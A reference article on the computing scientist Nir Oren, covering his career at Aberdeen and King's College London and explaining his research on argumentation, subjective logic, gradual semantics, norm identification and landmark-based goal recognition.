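# Nir Oren: career, research on argumentation and agents, and public statements

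## Education, posts and collaborators

Nir Oren is a professor of computing science at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland. Oren studies how autonomous computer programs, and the people who work with them, should decide what to believe and do. The university's staff profile, *Professor Nir Oren*, lists formal argumentation, computational trust and reasoning about norms as specialisms. In August 2026 it listed 173 publications and two senior posts, Dean for Research Performance and director for AI and big data in the university's interdisciplinary institute.

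### Agents, arguments and norms

In this field, an agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions to pursue goals. A multi-agent system has several agents, which may cooperate, compete or deceive. Oren's main interest, according to a personal web page, is what agents, human or artificial, should believe or choose to do under uncertainty and among others who may be malicious. For example, a retailer's ordering program might deal with a haulier's scheduling program. Neither controls the other and each has information the other lacks, so they need rules, a way to settle disagreements, and a way to judge how far to rely on each other.

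Formal argumentation is the study of rules for deciding which of a set of conflicting arguments to accept. The simplest version leaves out the content of the arguments and uses only an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Suppose argument A is that we should take the coast road because it is the shortest route. Argument B, which attacks A, is that a driver has reported a flood there. Argument C, which attacks B, is that the driver was on a different road. Nothing attacks C, so a reasoner accepts C and rejects B. A is then acceptable again because its only attacker has been rejected. The method is harder to apply when two arguments attack each other, and this simple version gives a rumour the same weight as a measurement.

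A norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition that an agent can follow or break. A rule that no agent could break would need no monitoring or penalties. *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, by Miles, Oren and colleagues, gives working definitions: an obligation is a statement that an agent playing a given role should do something, and a prohibition is a statement that it should not. A permission is an exception to a prohibition, so it has no meaning where nothing forbids the act. In their example, a contract for looking after aircraft engines, the manufacturer must service engines within the customer's preferred time in at least 90% of cases. It must not supply engines containing parts that unapproved airlines have used, but it may supply engines with parts from airlines on an approved list. Such norms can conflict, as when two airlines need service at the same moment and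 the manufacturer has the resources for only one.

A BDI agent is programmed in terms of beliefs (the information it holds), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Cardoso, Logan and colleagues write in *Resilience, Reliability, and Coordination in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that such an agent must repeatedly choose which plan to use for a goal and which of the plans under way to advance next. The second choice can go wrong even if every plan is sound. For example, a robot may photograph a pipe first and use up the battery it needs to drive back to its charger.

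Computational trust covers the methods an agent uses to decide how far to rely on another. Cardoso and colleagues distinguish trust in the narrow sense, which comes from an agent's own dealings with another, from reputation, which comes from third parties. An agent can combine the two to rank possible partners, then avoid the worst or watch them more closely.

### Career

Oren's earliest work on record is *Evolving Neural Networks for the Capture Game*, a 2002 paper by George Konidaris, Dylan Shell and Oren for a South African postgraduate symposium. It lists all three at the School of Computer Science at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. They proposed using a genetic algorithm to evolve neural networks that play a simplified form of Go, usually on a nine-by-nine board, in which the first player to capture a piece wins. The algorithm scores a population of candidate networks,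 combines the better ones and repeats the process.

Scoring was the main difficulty. Networks that train against a fixed, hand-written opponent rarely become much better than that opponent, while networks that play only one another tend to converge too early on a single strong type. The three were interested in "arms races", in which two competing populations keep forcing each other to improve. The paper mainly presented research questions and a first distributed system rather than findings. It also doesn't establish where Oren took a first degree. Oren probably studied at Witwatersrand, based on an address and a postgraduate symposium, but these don't show a qualification.

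Only one item is below the Capture Game paper in the University of Aberdeen's list. It applies a similar evolutionary technique to tf.idf, a standard formula for ranking documents by how often they contain a search word and how rare that word is in other documents. By 2005 Oren had moved on to agents, with a journal article on "virtual organisations", groups of agents that pool their services across a network of shared computers.

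Oren completed a doctorate at Aberdeen in 2007. In the thesis, *An argumentation framework supporting evidential reasoning with applications to contract monitoring*, Oren (2007) developed a way to argue from uncertain evidence. By 26 November of that year Oren had moved to the Department of Computer Science at King's College London, according to *Nir Oren Visiting*, a short notice of a guest talk that simon (2007) posted on the website of an argumentation research group in Dundee. The chapter on electronic contracts also places Oren at King's, and it cites web pages consulted in November 2008. Neither source gives a job title.

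Oren later returned to Aberdeen, but the staff profile has no start date for a lectureship or for the chair. Oren is listed on an Aberdeen project that began in September 2012, and the university's research portal credits Oren as a creator of a data set that the university issued in 2014. Oren therefore returned between late 2008 and 2014, probably by September 2012.

Oren probably became a professor before 2019, but the available sources do not prove it. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, in which Wamberto Vasconcelos acknowledges the grant behind a 2012 project, thanks "Dr. Nir Oren", which suggests that the promotion came later. The *List of Awards* from the UK's Natural Environment Research Council names "Professor N Oren" on a grant that started in February 2019, although a funder may update a title after the award. The first firmly dated evidence is from April 2024, when the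 University of Aberdeen listed Oren's position as "Personal Chair", a professorship conferred on an individual rather than attached to a standing post.

Oren was Head of Computing Science by 1 January 2020, according to the author page *Nir Oren* at Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine that published an article by Oren on that date. The page does not show when the headship began or ended.

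Oren then held university-wide posts, and in April 2024 was Dean for Knowledge and Understanding and Director of Research. The University of Aberdeen still listed both titles in September 2024. By December 2025 it listed Oren as Dean for Research Performance instead, and no longer listed the research directorship. Oren's profile also newly included FHEA (Fellow of the Higher Education Academy), a professional recognition for university teaching.

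Oren's most recent post is in AI. In April 2026 the University of Aberdeen listed only the deanship and the chair, but by August it had added the institute directorship. A second university page, *Data and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the title as Interdisciplinary Director for Data and Artificial Intelligence and includes a statement by Oren about the university's plans. The director's job is to connect data and AI research across departments, in areas such as farming, health and energy. The post seems to predate Oren's tenure, since a profile on a Scottish AI website, *Georgios Leontidis*, gives the same title to Leontidis, a professor of machine learning at Aberdeen.

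### Collaborators and the Aberdeen agents group

Oren co-wrote papers on the doctoral topic with Timothy Norman and Alun Preece, both then in Aberdeen's computing department. Their *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007, presents a system for arguing from evidence that may be unreliable. *Argument Based Contract Enforcement*, also by the three, covers the case where proving each fact costs an agent something. The agent may then do better to let a breach of contract pass, so it has to compare the cost of the proof with the compensation it would win.

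Oren continued to work with Norman after moving to London. Oren, at King's, and Norman, at Aberdeen, wrote in *Semantics for Evidence-Based Argumentation* about how several arguments can jointly support or attack another. Agents at Aberdeen's *Publications* also lists joint work by the two from 2016 on argumentation frameworks that use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

At King's, Oren worked with his colleague Michael Luck on electronic contracts. They were still collaborating in 2017, when they released a data set with Vasconcelos, Felipe Meneguzzi and Odinaldo Rodrigues.

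Meneguzzi also worked on the contracts at King's, and by 2022 had joined Oren at Aberdeen. Most of their later joint papers are about observing an agent and inferring what it is doing. With Ramon Fraga Pereira, they developed methods for goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from the actions observed so far. The three shared a prize in August 2024. They also studied how to detect that an agent has abandoned a commitment, and where to place sensors so that an observer can follow a plan. Meneguzzi and Oren worked with Stephen Cranefield and Tony Savarimuthu on another paper, which used Bayesian probability to identify norms.

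Oren's work with Vasconcelos centers on giving reasons. They wrote with the linguist Kees van Deemter about using arguments to explain plans. They also worked with Quratul-ain Mahesar on recovering an agent's preferences from the arguments it accepts, and with Cranefield on what it would take for an artificial agent to be accountable for its decisions.

Bruno Yun's work with Oren is the most mathematical. Several of their papers concern gradual semantics, rules that give each argument a degree of acceptability instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. With Srdjan Vesic and the Aberdeen physicist Murilo Baptista, they studied the inverse problem of finding the initial weights that would produce a desired set of degrees or a desired ranking. Yun, Vesic and Oren also showed how to represent a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone, as the outcome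 of an argument. Baptista has also worked with Oren and Juan Afanador on delegation, where one agent passes a task to another, which may pass it on again.

When Cardoso and colleagues described the Agents at Aberdeen group (A3) in 2022, its five academics were Oren, Meneguzzi, Yun, Rafael Cardoso and Brian Logan. Several had joined in the previous two years. The group aimed to build agents that work well with one another, behave predictably in teams with people, and cope with unexpected changes in their surroundings.

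Among the group's members, Cardoso helped build a tool that monitors a robot's messages while it runs and checks them against formal requirements. Logan worked on agents with limited time, money or battery power, and on how an agent should manage several plans at once. Meneguzzi worked on automated planning, and a planner from the group won the hierarchical track of the 2020 International Planning Competition. Yun and Oren did most of the group's work on argumentation, and Oren also did its work on trust. Oren's personal page lists a different group in the department, Agents, Reasoning and Knowledge, and neither source explains how the two groups are related.

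### Funded projects

The work at King's was part of CONTRACT, a project that the European Commission co-funded under its Sixth Framework Programme (FP6-034418). It aimed to let businesses' software make agreements that other software could read, check for conflicts and monitor. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the consortium consisted of one large industrial partner, three universities, a research institute and three smaller firms. Besides aircraft maintenance, the partners planned tests in insurance settlement, software supply and certification testing. Oren was one of five King's researchers among the eight authors of the chapter describing the project's design, and was listed second, which shows that he had a substantial part in the research but not that he had a management role.

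The University of Aberdeen project Scrutable Autonomous Systems (SAsSy) aimed to let people question the plans that a group of agents had made together and get an answer they could follow. The university dates the project from 14 September 2012 to 31 January 2016. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded it under grant EP/J012084/1. The project's web page, *Scrutable Autonomous Systems (SAsSy)*, lists Oren among eight people and names Vasconcelos as the contact, but it does not give individual roles.

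Oren's role is clearest in NERC grant NE/S012354/1, which ran from 10 February 2019 to 9 August 2022. D. Iossifova of the University of Manchester led it, and Oren was one of seven co-investigators, alongside Baptista and researchers from Tongji University, the University of Tokyo and Manchester Metropolitan University. The total award, including Aberdeen's share, was £323,768.

Other papers by Oren concern on-demand transport, in which vehicles run at passengers' request rather than to a timetable. The University of Aberdeen's publication list includes one he wrote with a large team that included Norman, J. D. Nelson and C. D. Emele. Another, with M. Egan, M. Schaefer and M. Jakob, proposes a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both submit prices. An article on hybrid mechanisms for the same kind of service followed in a transport engineering journal in 2019. The list does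 not link these papers to a grant.

### Editorial work

Oren co-edited the proceedings of the 2014 workshops on coordination, organisations, institutions and norms (COIN) with Aditya Ghose, Pankaj Telang and John Thangarajah. The workshops cover how to keep order among agents that nobody fully controls, a topic close to the centre of his research.

The other volume is the proceedings of Medical Image Understanding and Analysis, a conference held in Aberdeen from 19 to 21 July 2023. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists Oren and Leontidis among the editors. Oren's publications from the same period also include conference abstracts on detecting bleeding in the brain with field-cycling imaging, a form of scanning that uses low magnetic fields.

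## Arguing from uncertain evidence

### Which arguments to accept

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks in 1995. Each attack in a framework is written as an ordered pair, with the attacker first and its target second. The coast-road example has two attacks. In (B, A), the flood report attacks the case for the coast road, and in (C, B), the claim that the driver was elsewhere attacks the report.

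The most cautious rule for deciding what to accept works in rounds. In each round, a reasoner accepts every argument that has no remaining attackers, then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. The process stops when nothing changes. In the example, the reasoner accepts C in the first round and A in the second. If the driver insists on having been on the coast road, B also attacks C. Every argument then has an attacker, so the reasoner accepts nothing in the first round and all three arguments stay undecided. Less cautious rules allow two answers, accepting either both A and C or B alone.

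The obvious next step is to ask how reliable the driver is, and the framework has nowhere to record the answer.

### The doctoral framework

Oren's thesis framework has two levels. The abstract level leaves out the content of arguments, while the concrete level is based on subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's calculus for opinions held under uncertainty. The 2007 paper with Norman and Preece describes a concrete-level system for self-interested agents who must agree on some facts about the world but can see only part of it and have no trusted third party to settle the matter.

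An opinion about a claim is a triple (b, d, u) of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, each between 0 and 1, with b + d + u = 1. The third number distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. An agent with the opinion (0, 0, 1) knows nothing about the claim, while one with (0.5, 0.5, 0) has plenty of evidence, split evenly for and against. A single probability of one half could represent either case. Jøsang's full version has a fourth number for prior probability, which Oren and colleagues dropped to keep their system simple.

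They describe three of the logic's operators. Negation swaps belief and disbelief. Discounting handles hearsay: if an agent's trust in a source is (b1, d1, u1) and the source reports (b2, d2, u2), the agent's own opinion becomes

(b1 × b2, b1 × d2, d1 + u1 + b1 × u2).

For example, using numbers that are not from the paper, suppose we have trust of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in a source that reports (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Belief is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, disbelief is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Distrust of the source becomes uncertainty about the claim, not disbelief in it. If a known liar says it is raining, we learn nothing about whether it is raining or dry.

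The third operator, independent consensus, merges two opinions about the same claim and treats them equally. With k = u1 + u2 − u1 × u2, the merged belief is (b1 × u2 + b2 × u1) / k, disbelief follows the same pattern, and uncertainty is u1 × u2 / k. Continuing the example, suppose a second source also leaves the agent with (0.56, 0.08, 0.36). The merged opinion is about (0.68, 0.10, 0.22), so agreement raises belief and reduces uncertainty. If the second source had instead led to (0.08, 0.56, 0.36), the merged opinion would be about (0.39, 0.39, 0.22). Uncertainty would still fall, but the agent would be no closer to a decision because belief and disbelief would be equal. The operator assumes that the sources are independent, so if two witnesses had read the same newspaper, merging their opinions would make the agent far too sure.

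In the paper, a sensor is anything that can report on part of the world, such as a thermometer or a witness. Several sensors may cover the same fact, some are more reliable than others, and a reading may cost money. Each sensor has an associated opinion about its reliability, which the system uses to discount its reports.

Argument schemes are used to draw conclusions from reports. They are common patterns of reasoning, such as "this person is an expert in the subject and says so, so it is probably true". Each scheme consists of premises, conclusions and two functions. One function determines whether the argument can be used, and the other calculates an opinion on the conclusion from the opinions on the premises. In the paper's version of "A; A implies B; therefore B", the argument can be used only if belief in both premises is at least 0.5, and the conclusion gets the weaker of the two opinions.

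The first function also determines who bears the burden of proof. An ordinary premise needs enough belief, so someone has to produce evidence for it, but a default premise only needs disbelief to stay below a threshold. In the scheme for expert opinion, the premise that the witness is an expert is a default. Under total ignorance, (0, 0, 1), disbelief is zero and the argument holds, so anyone who doubts the witness has to supply the evidence. This distinction would be harder to draw with only one number per claim, which is probably the paper's best argument for using three.

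Accrual occurs when several arguments bear on one conclusion. Oren and colleagues merge these arguments by consensus unless a more specific one takes over. If one argument's premises include all of another's and the two share a conclusion, the more specific argument replaces the other for that conclusion only. In their example, adapted from the legal theorist Henry Prakken, rain and heat are each a reason not to go for a run, but some runners like the two together. For such a runner, the "hot and raining" argument replaces the two simpler ones, and the runner goes out. If rain is also a reason not to hang out the washing, that reason still applies. If somebody then defeats the "hot and raining" argument, the two simpler arguments against running apply again.

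The agents exchange all this in a dialogue game. On each turn, an agent may put forward arguments, take sensor readings, or pass. Agents cannot withdraw arguments they have made public. The game ends when a full round changes nothing, which must happen eventually if there are finitely many arguments and sensors. To choose a move, an agent looks one step ahead. It lists the available combinations of arguments and readings, works out which facts would count as proved after each, and picks the combination with the highest value minus the cost of the readings.

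The paper's example is an invented dispute between two suppliers of material for a bridge, each of which wants little of its own material to be used.

- The steel supplier takes a reading that suggests sand and argues that sandy ground calls for concrete.
- The concrete supplier takes a second reading, which suggests there is no sand, and the argument fails.
- The steel supplier revives it by calling a geologist.
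- The concrete supplier replies that rock and sand together call for steel, which is a more specific argument and takes over.
- The steel supplier answers that fast water means mud, and mud calls for concrete.

Who wins depends on how much belief the parties require before they treat a claim as proved.

That dialogue is the paper's only demonstration, so the case for the framework rests on what it can express, not on measured results. Oren and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The network of arguments cannot contain loops, which rules out claims such as "a holds exactly when b does". An agent usually needs a sensor reading before it can assert anything, and they consider several ways round this but find none fully satisfying. Because agents look only one step ahead, an agent may pay for a reading that its opponent overturns on the next turn. The system also needs a reliability opinion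 for every sensor, a price for readings and a value for every outcome, all of which the paper takes as given.

The UK's e-Science Core Programme and British Telecom paid for part of the work. Oren and colleagues continued it within the International Technology Alliance, a research programme that the British defence ministry and the US Army's research laboratory funded together.

### Degrees of acceptability

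Oren's later work with Yun returns to Dung's networks of attacks, including those with loops, and assigns numbers to the arguments themselves. Libman, Oren and Yun (2026) say in *Bases for Weighted Gradual Semantics and Inverse Problems in Argumentation Theory* that sorting arguments into justified, unjustified and unknown is too strict, because people may see some arguments as more justified than others. A weighted gradual semantics takes an initial weight between 0 and 1 for each argument, representing its strength before any attacks are considered, and returns a degree of acceptability that takes the attacks into account.

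The rule that appears most often in this work is the weighted h-categoriser:

degree of a = weight of a / (1 + the sum of the degrees of a's attackers).

An argument without attackers has a degree equal to its weight. Where attacks form a loop, the degrees depend on one another, so the calculation starts from the weights and applies the formula repeatedly until the degrees settle. For example, an argument of weight 1 that attacks itself settles at a degree of about 0.618.

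Of the two other rules that recur, the max-based rule counts only the strongest attacker, and the card-based rule gives most importance to the number of attackers. The choice of rule can greatly change how an argument ranks. Libman and colleagues give an example with four arguments whose initial weights are 0.43, 0.39, 0.92 and 0.30. All four attack the argument weighted 0.92, including that argument itself. It ranks first under the max-based rule with a degree of 0.58, second under the h-categoriser with 0.38, and last under the card-based rule with 0.17.

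### The inverse problem

The inverse problem runs this calculation backwards, from the wanted degrees to the weights. For the h-categoriser the answer follows from rearranging the formula:

weight of a = degree of a × (1 + the sum of the degrees of a's attackers).

Suppose b attacks a, and we want degrees of 0.4 for b and 0.5 for a. Nothing attacks b, so its weight is 0.4. The weight of a is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. If we wanted 0.8 for a instead, its weight would have to be 1.12, which is not allowed, so no weights can produce that pair of degrees.

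Before Oren used this formula, he, Yun and colleagues found weights by trial and error. Their 2022 paper, *Inverse Problems for Gradual Semantics*, starts with a desired ranking of the arguments and works in two phases. The first phase picks a target degree for each level of the ranking. Under the h-categoriser, an argument of weight 1 with n attackers always keeps a degree of at least 1 / (1 + n), so the top level's target can be roughly that figure, and each lower level's target can be below the one above. The second phase adjusts one argument's weight at a time by bisection: it tries the midpoint of the possible range, checks whether the resulting degree is too high or too low, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. Each adjustment also changes the degrees of other arguments, so the order matters.

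They tested five orders for adjusting the arguments on artificial networks of 10 to 150 arguments, with 15 runs for each size and a random ranking with five levels. Adjusting whichever argument was furthest from its target in relative terms was the only order that always found a solution. With that order, the program adjusted each argument at most about twice. Running time grew faster than the number of arguments, because evaluating a larger network takes longer.

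The experiments support the method on networks of that kind, but Oren and colleagues conjectured, and did not prove, that the target degrees are always reachable and that the three rules have the properties bisection needs. They also showed that some other rules have no general solution. Under one of these, the iterative schema, if a attacks b and nothing attacks a, then a always ends at 1 and b at 0, so no choice of weights can rank b higher.

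Later in 2022, Oren, Yun, Libman and Baptista took the exact approach in *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics*. They proved that, for a class of rules, two different sets of weights can never give the same degrees, so there is at most one solution.

The 2026 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* puts these results into a general theory. Libman and colleagues ask five questions about any such rule:

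- Can we compute the weights behind a given set of degrees, and tell when there are none?
- Is there only one set of weights for each achievable set of degrees?
- Do small changes in weights make only small changes in degrees, and the reverse?
- Can we achieve any desired ratios between the degrees, if necessary by scaling them all down?
- If a set of degrees is achievable, is every scaled-down version of it achievable too?

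They define a large family of rules and prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the answers are yes. The same theory shows that the repeated calculation always settles on a single answer, which other researchers had proved separately for each of the three main rules. It also gives formulas for the weights, so these rules no longer need the search by bisection.

The scaling result is easiest to see on the four-argument network. Suppose we want the argument that all four attack, itself included, to be twice as acceptable as each of the others. No weights can produce degrees of 1 and 0.5, because that argument attacks itself. Multiplying both degrees by 0.4 gives 0.4 and 0.2, which the weights 0.20, 0.24, 0.80 and 0.20 produce. The article attributes these weights to the card-based rule, but they fit the h-categoriser. A preprint of the work, *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation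 Theory* (Libman, Oren and Yun, 2024), gives the largest factor that works as about 0.463.

The card-based rule fails the third question because it counts every attacker with a weight above zero in full, even if that weight is negligible. If argument a has weight 0.8 and its only attacker has weight 0.01, a's degree is about 0.40, but it jumps to 0.8 if the attacker's weight drops to zero. An early example in the article lists this rule among those that pass, but the later formal result excludes it.

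The article also compares the sets of degrees possible under each rule. Any set possible under the card-based rule is possible under the h-categoriser, and any set possible under the h-categoriser is possible under the max-based rule. The article adds a new rule based on the geometric mean of the attackers' degrees and extends the theory to attacks that differ in strength.

Libman and colleagues see dialogue as the main use, because people tend to reveal how convincing they find an argument overall but not the weight they started with. A program that recovered the weights could predict how the same person would react to a new argument. It could also distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. If some allowed weights produce the degrees a speaker wants, the parties can argue about those weights. If none do, the speaker has to add or remove arguments or attacks. The article does not test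 these proposals on real dialogues.

In a related problem, the weights and degrees are known but the attacks are unknown. Oren and Yun showed that finding a suitable set of attacks is NP-complete for the h-categoriser and the card-based rule, so no known method is fast on every large case. They conceded that the problem is somewhat abstract and has limited real-world use. The University of Aberdeen lists a 2026 working paper by Oren, Yun, Vesic and A. Zaninotto on when an inverse solution exists for argumentation with preferences.

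### Whether people can supply the numbers

The approach depends on numbers that somebody has to provide, and the main objection to it appears in Oren's own papers. Oren and Yun (2026) write in *Bounding Acceptability Degrees and Eliciting Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* that people struggle to give precise values and confuse an argument's initial weight with its final degree. As evidence of this confusion, they cite experiments by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues on reinstated arguments, such as A in the coast-road example, which becomes acceptable again once C defeats its attacker. People gave such arguments lower strength, which suggests that they had already taken the attacks into account. Asking about arguments one at a time does not solve this, because people may remember the earlier ones when they judge the later ones.

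Solving the inverse problem partly addresses these difficulties. If people naturally report final degrees, the weights can be computed from them. This deals with the confusion between the two, but it still requires people to give exact degrees, so the lack of precision remains.

Oren and Yun let a person give a range for each argument's final degree instead of a precise value, much as the UN's climate panel ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The software then checks whether any allowed weights produce degrees within all the ranges at once. Suppose argument a attacks argument b, and the person puts a between 0.8 and 1. Under the h-categoriser, b can then reach at most 1 / 1.8, or about 0.556, and only 0.5 if a is at its maximum. A range for b of 0.3 to 0.5 is fully consistent. With 0.3 to 0.7, only some combinations are possible, and the software can lower the top of the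 range without losing any valid answer. A range of 0.6 to 0.7 is impossible, so the person has to revise something.

The longer version, *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (Oren and Yun, 2025), offers two ways to repair impossible ranges by lowering their bottom ends. One lowers the ranges of all the arguments together, in proportions that depend on the penalty for changing each. The other tries every subset of arguments and keeps the repair with the lowest penalty, but this search takes far too long on large networks. On random networks of 4 to 14 arguments, 40 of each size, the second method found repairs with lower penalties under the h-categoriser. Its advantage under the other two rules shrank as the networks grew.

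These tests show that the repairs work computationally. Oren and Yun left evaluation with people to future work, so we don't know whether users find ranges easier to give or would recognise the resulting weights as their own. To use the repair methods, users must also supply a cost for changing each argument, although they can set all the costs equal.

I think the harder problem is that the recovered weights are only right if the person reasons by the rule the software assumes.

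With the earlier degrees of 0.4 for b and 0.5 for a, the h-categoriser and the max-based rule both assign a weight of 0.7 to a. The card-based rule would need 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, so software built on it would tell someone who gave those degrees that their judgement was impossible. Oren and Yun suggest investigating this by encoding published ranges, such as those of the climate panel, and seeing which rule makes them least inconsistent.

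A separate group, Civit and four co-authors, has tried another way to set the starting weights, deriving them from a user's preferences between arguments (*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, 2026). They tested the method in a robotics setting and recommended how to choose a rule in practice.

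## Norms, trust and recognising goals

### Contracts as norms

Oren's thesis and the later work at King's both dealt with contract monitoring. If a contract is a set of norms, a program can check each clause separately. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes three usual parts of a norm: whether it obliges or prohibits, the situations in which it applies, and the behaviour it requires.

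Suppose a supplier must deliver goods within three days of an order. This obligation comes into force when the customer places the order and expires once the supplier delivers on time. If the supplier hasn't delivered by the end of day three, it has broken the obligation, and a further one, such as a refund, may come into force. By contrast, if the supplier must not use another carrier while the order is open, a single handover to one breaks this prohibition immediately, but a monitor can confirm compliance only when the order closes.

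The monitor also needs evidence, and reports may conflict. For example, the courier's log may record a delivery that the customer denies receiving. The monitor can use the doctoral framework to weigh such reports.

### Inferring unwritten norms

An agent that joins an existing group may have no contract that sets out the group's norms. In some earlier methods, an agent learns norms by watching for punishments, but it learns little this way if nearly everyone complies. In Oren and Meneguzzi's method, the agent instead watches compliant agents and compares what they do with what they could have done.

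The observer needs a plan library, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones and eventually into single actions. A plan recogniser uses the library to identify the task that a sequence of actions carries out, much as a parser recovers the grammar of a sentence. A planner then lists the other ways of doing the same task from the same starting point. Anything the agents do every time may be obligatory. If they could have done something but never do it in any observed run, it may be prohibited.

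The paper uses the example of a journey from Aberdeen to Paris under a rule against passing through London. Suppose the other routes go through Amsterdam and Dublin. The first traveller goes through Amsterdam, so the observer lists Amsterdam as possibly obligatory and London and Dublin as possibly prohibited. The second goes through Dublin, which shows that Dublin is not prohibited and Amsterdam is not obligatory, so only London is still listed as possibly prohibited.

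This basic method assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so a single traveller who passes through London permanently removes the prohibition from the observer's list. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose an extension that counts the evidence for and against each possible norm and keeps the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

The extension has an error as printed. It never increases the count against an obligation, so anything an agent has ever done passes as a possible obligation. After an agent travels through London once, the procedure would list passing through London as both obligatory and prohibited. A final check deletes any such contradictory pair, so the procedure would lose the prohibition it was meant to keep. Counting the runs in which agents skipped a task would probably fix this.

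The paper reports no test of the extension. Its only evidence comes from an unpublished experiment with a simpler version, which did not take into account the task in which each norm applied. In the experiment, a new agent watched others drive around a simulated road network. Some norms required or banned particular places, and others banned manoeuvres such as left turns. The agent identified the norms when every driver complied, but it also inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys. The paper gives no figures for these results.

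More observations would not remove every error. Agents may avoid a road because it is slow or expensive, and the method can misclassify that preference as a prohibition. If norms block every route to a place, the method will list the place as prohibited too, although this matters little to an agent that obeys the other norms. The method also cannot represent obligations that arise from a breach, such as the supplier's refund.

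### Recognising goals from landmarks

Norm identification depends on knowing what the observed agents are trying to do. In the planning-based approach of Ramírez and Geffner, a recogniser has a description of the possible actions, a starting state and a list of candidate goals. For each candidate, it uses planning to test how well the observed actions fit a good plan for that goal. This can be slow because planning takes a lot of computation and each candidate needs its own test.

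In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) avoid most of this work by using landmarks, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. To test whether a fact is a landmark, their program removes every action that could produce it and checks whether the goal is still reachable. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the program uses a simplified problem in which facts stay true once they become true. This finds only some of the landmarks, but the program has to do it only once per problem.

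The program then marks off the landmarks that the observed actions have reached. It can also mark off some landmarks that the observer did not see the agent reach. If the landmarks for a journey are A, B, C and D in that order, and the observer sees the agent arrive at C, the agent must already have passed A and B.

The goal-completion score is the share of landmarks achieved for each part of a goal, averaged over the parts. The uniqueness score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidates share:

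weight of a landmark = 1 / (number of candidate goals that have it)

uniqueness score = total weight of achieved landmarks / total weight of all the goal's landmarks.

Suppose an agent in a kitchen is making either tea or coffee. Each goal has four landmarks. Both require a filled kettle and boiled water. Tea also requires tea leaves in the pot and brewed tea, while coffee requires grounds in the pot and brewed coffee. Once the agent has boiled the water, it has reached two landmarks for each goal, so the goals tie. If it then adds tea leaves, the goal completion score is 3/4 for tea and 2/4 for coffee. The uniqueness score gives each shared landmark a weight of 1/2 and each of the others a weight of 1, so tea has a clearer lead, with 2/3 to coffee's 1/3.

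In the paper's example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The observer sees only two moves, in which the agent takes E off A and puts it on D. RED is the true goal and has the highest score under both rules. Under goal completion, RED scores 0.66, BED 0.54 and SAD 0.58.

But these two moves are equally good evidence for RED and BED, since both words need E on top of D. RED scores higher than BED because block R is already free at the start, while B is underneath D. The scores include facts that were true before the agent acted, so a goal can score higher because it was already partly complete.

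Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always gets the highest score, possibly tied with others, when the observer sees every action without error. They exclude cases where one candidate goal is part of another. For example, someone walking to the far end of a street will look as if they are going to a shop halfway along until they pass it.

They tested the scores on thousands of problems from 15 planning domains. They compared the scores with Ramírez and Geffner's methods and with one by E-Martín and colleagues, which estimates costs from a graph of possible actions instead of running a planner repeatedly. The table gives results for the dock-worker robots domain, in which robots and cranes move containers. The observer saw half of each plan and had about seven candidate goals.

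| Method | True goal among those returned | Average goals returned | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal completion, top score only | 67% | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Goal completion, within 0.2 of the top | 100% | 3.9 | 0.58 |
| Uniqueness, top score only | 62% | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2009 | 73% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2010 | 33% | 2.0 | 1,502 |
| E-Martín and colleagues, 2015 | 99% | 6.3 | 56 |

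The landmark methods are clearly faster, but the accuracy figures are harder to interpret. A method counts as correct if its answer includes the true goal, so one that returns six out of seven goals will nearly always be correct, even though it rules out only one. Widening the margin around the top score makes the landmark method more accurate in the same way, by letting more goals into the answer.

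The landmark scores are least accurate when the observer has seen little of the plan. With a tenth of the plan visible in the blocks domain, goal completion found the true goal in 40% of cases when it returned only top-scoring goals. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method reached 87%, but it returned about eight of the 20 candidates. Goal completion was almost as accurate when it could return about nine. With so little evidence, the landmark method's main advantage was speed.

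Pereira and colleagues also added two false observations to each problem in four domains. In one, where an agent carries keys through a grid of locked cells, goal completion found the true goal in about 86% of cases with half the plan visible, compared with 4% for the 2009 method. In a kitchen domain with a quarter of the plan visible, goal completion fell to 11%. Uniqueness scored 89% there, but returned an average of 2.55 of the three possible goals.

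Landmarks can also narrow the list of possible goals before a slower method examines them. For complete plans in the blocks domain, this filtering cut the average time of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method from 6.1 to 1.6 seconds. But when only a tenth of the plan was visible, it reduced accuracy from 87% to 61% because it often discarded the true goal.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2020 and gave it the 2024 Prominent Paper Award. The judges cited its contribution to "accurate and efficient techniques for goal recognition".

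### Goal recognition with language models

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could do the same task without examples or extra training. Each model received the rules of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. It had to give every goal a likelihood, list the most likely ones, and then explain its answer.

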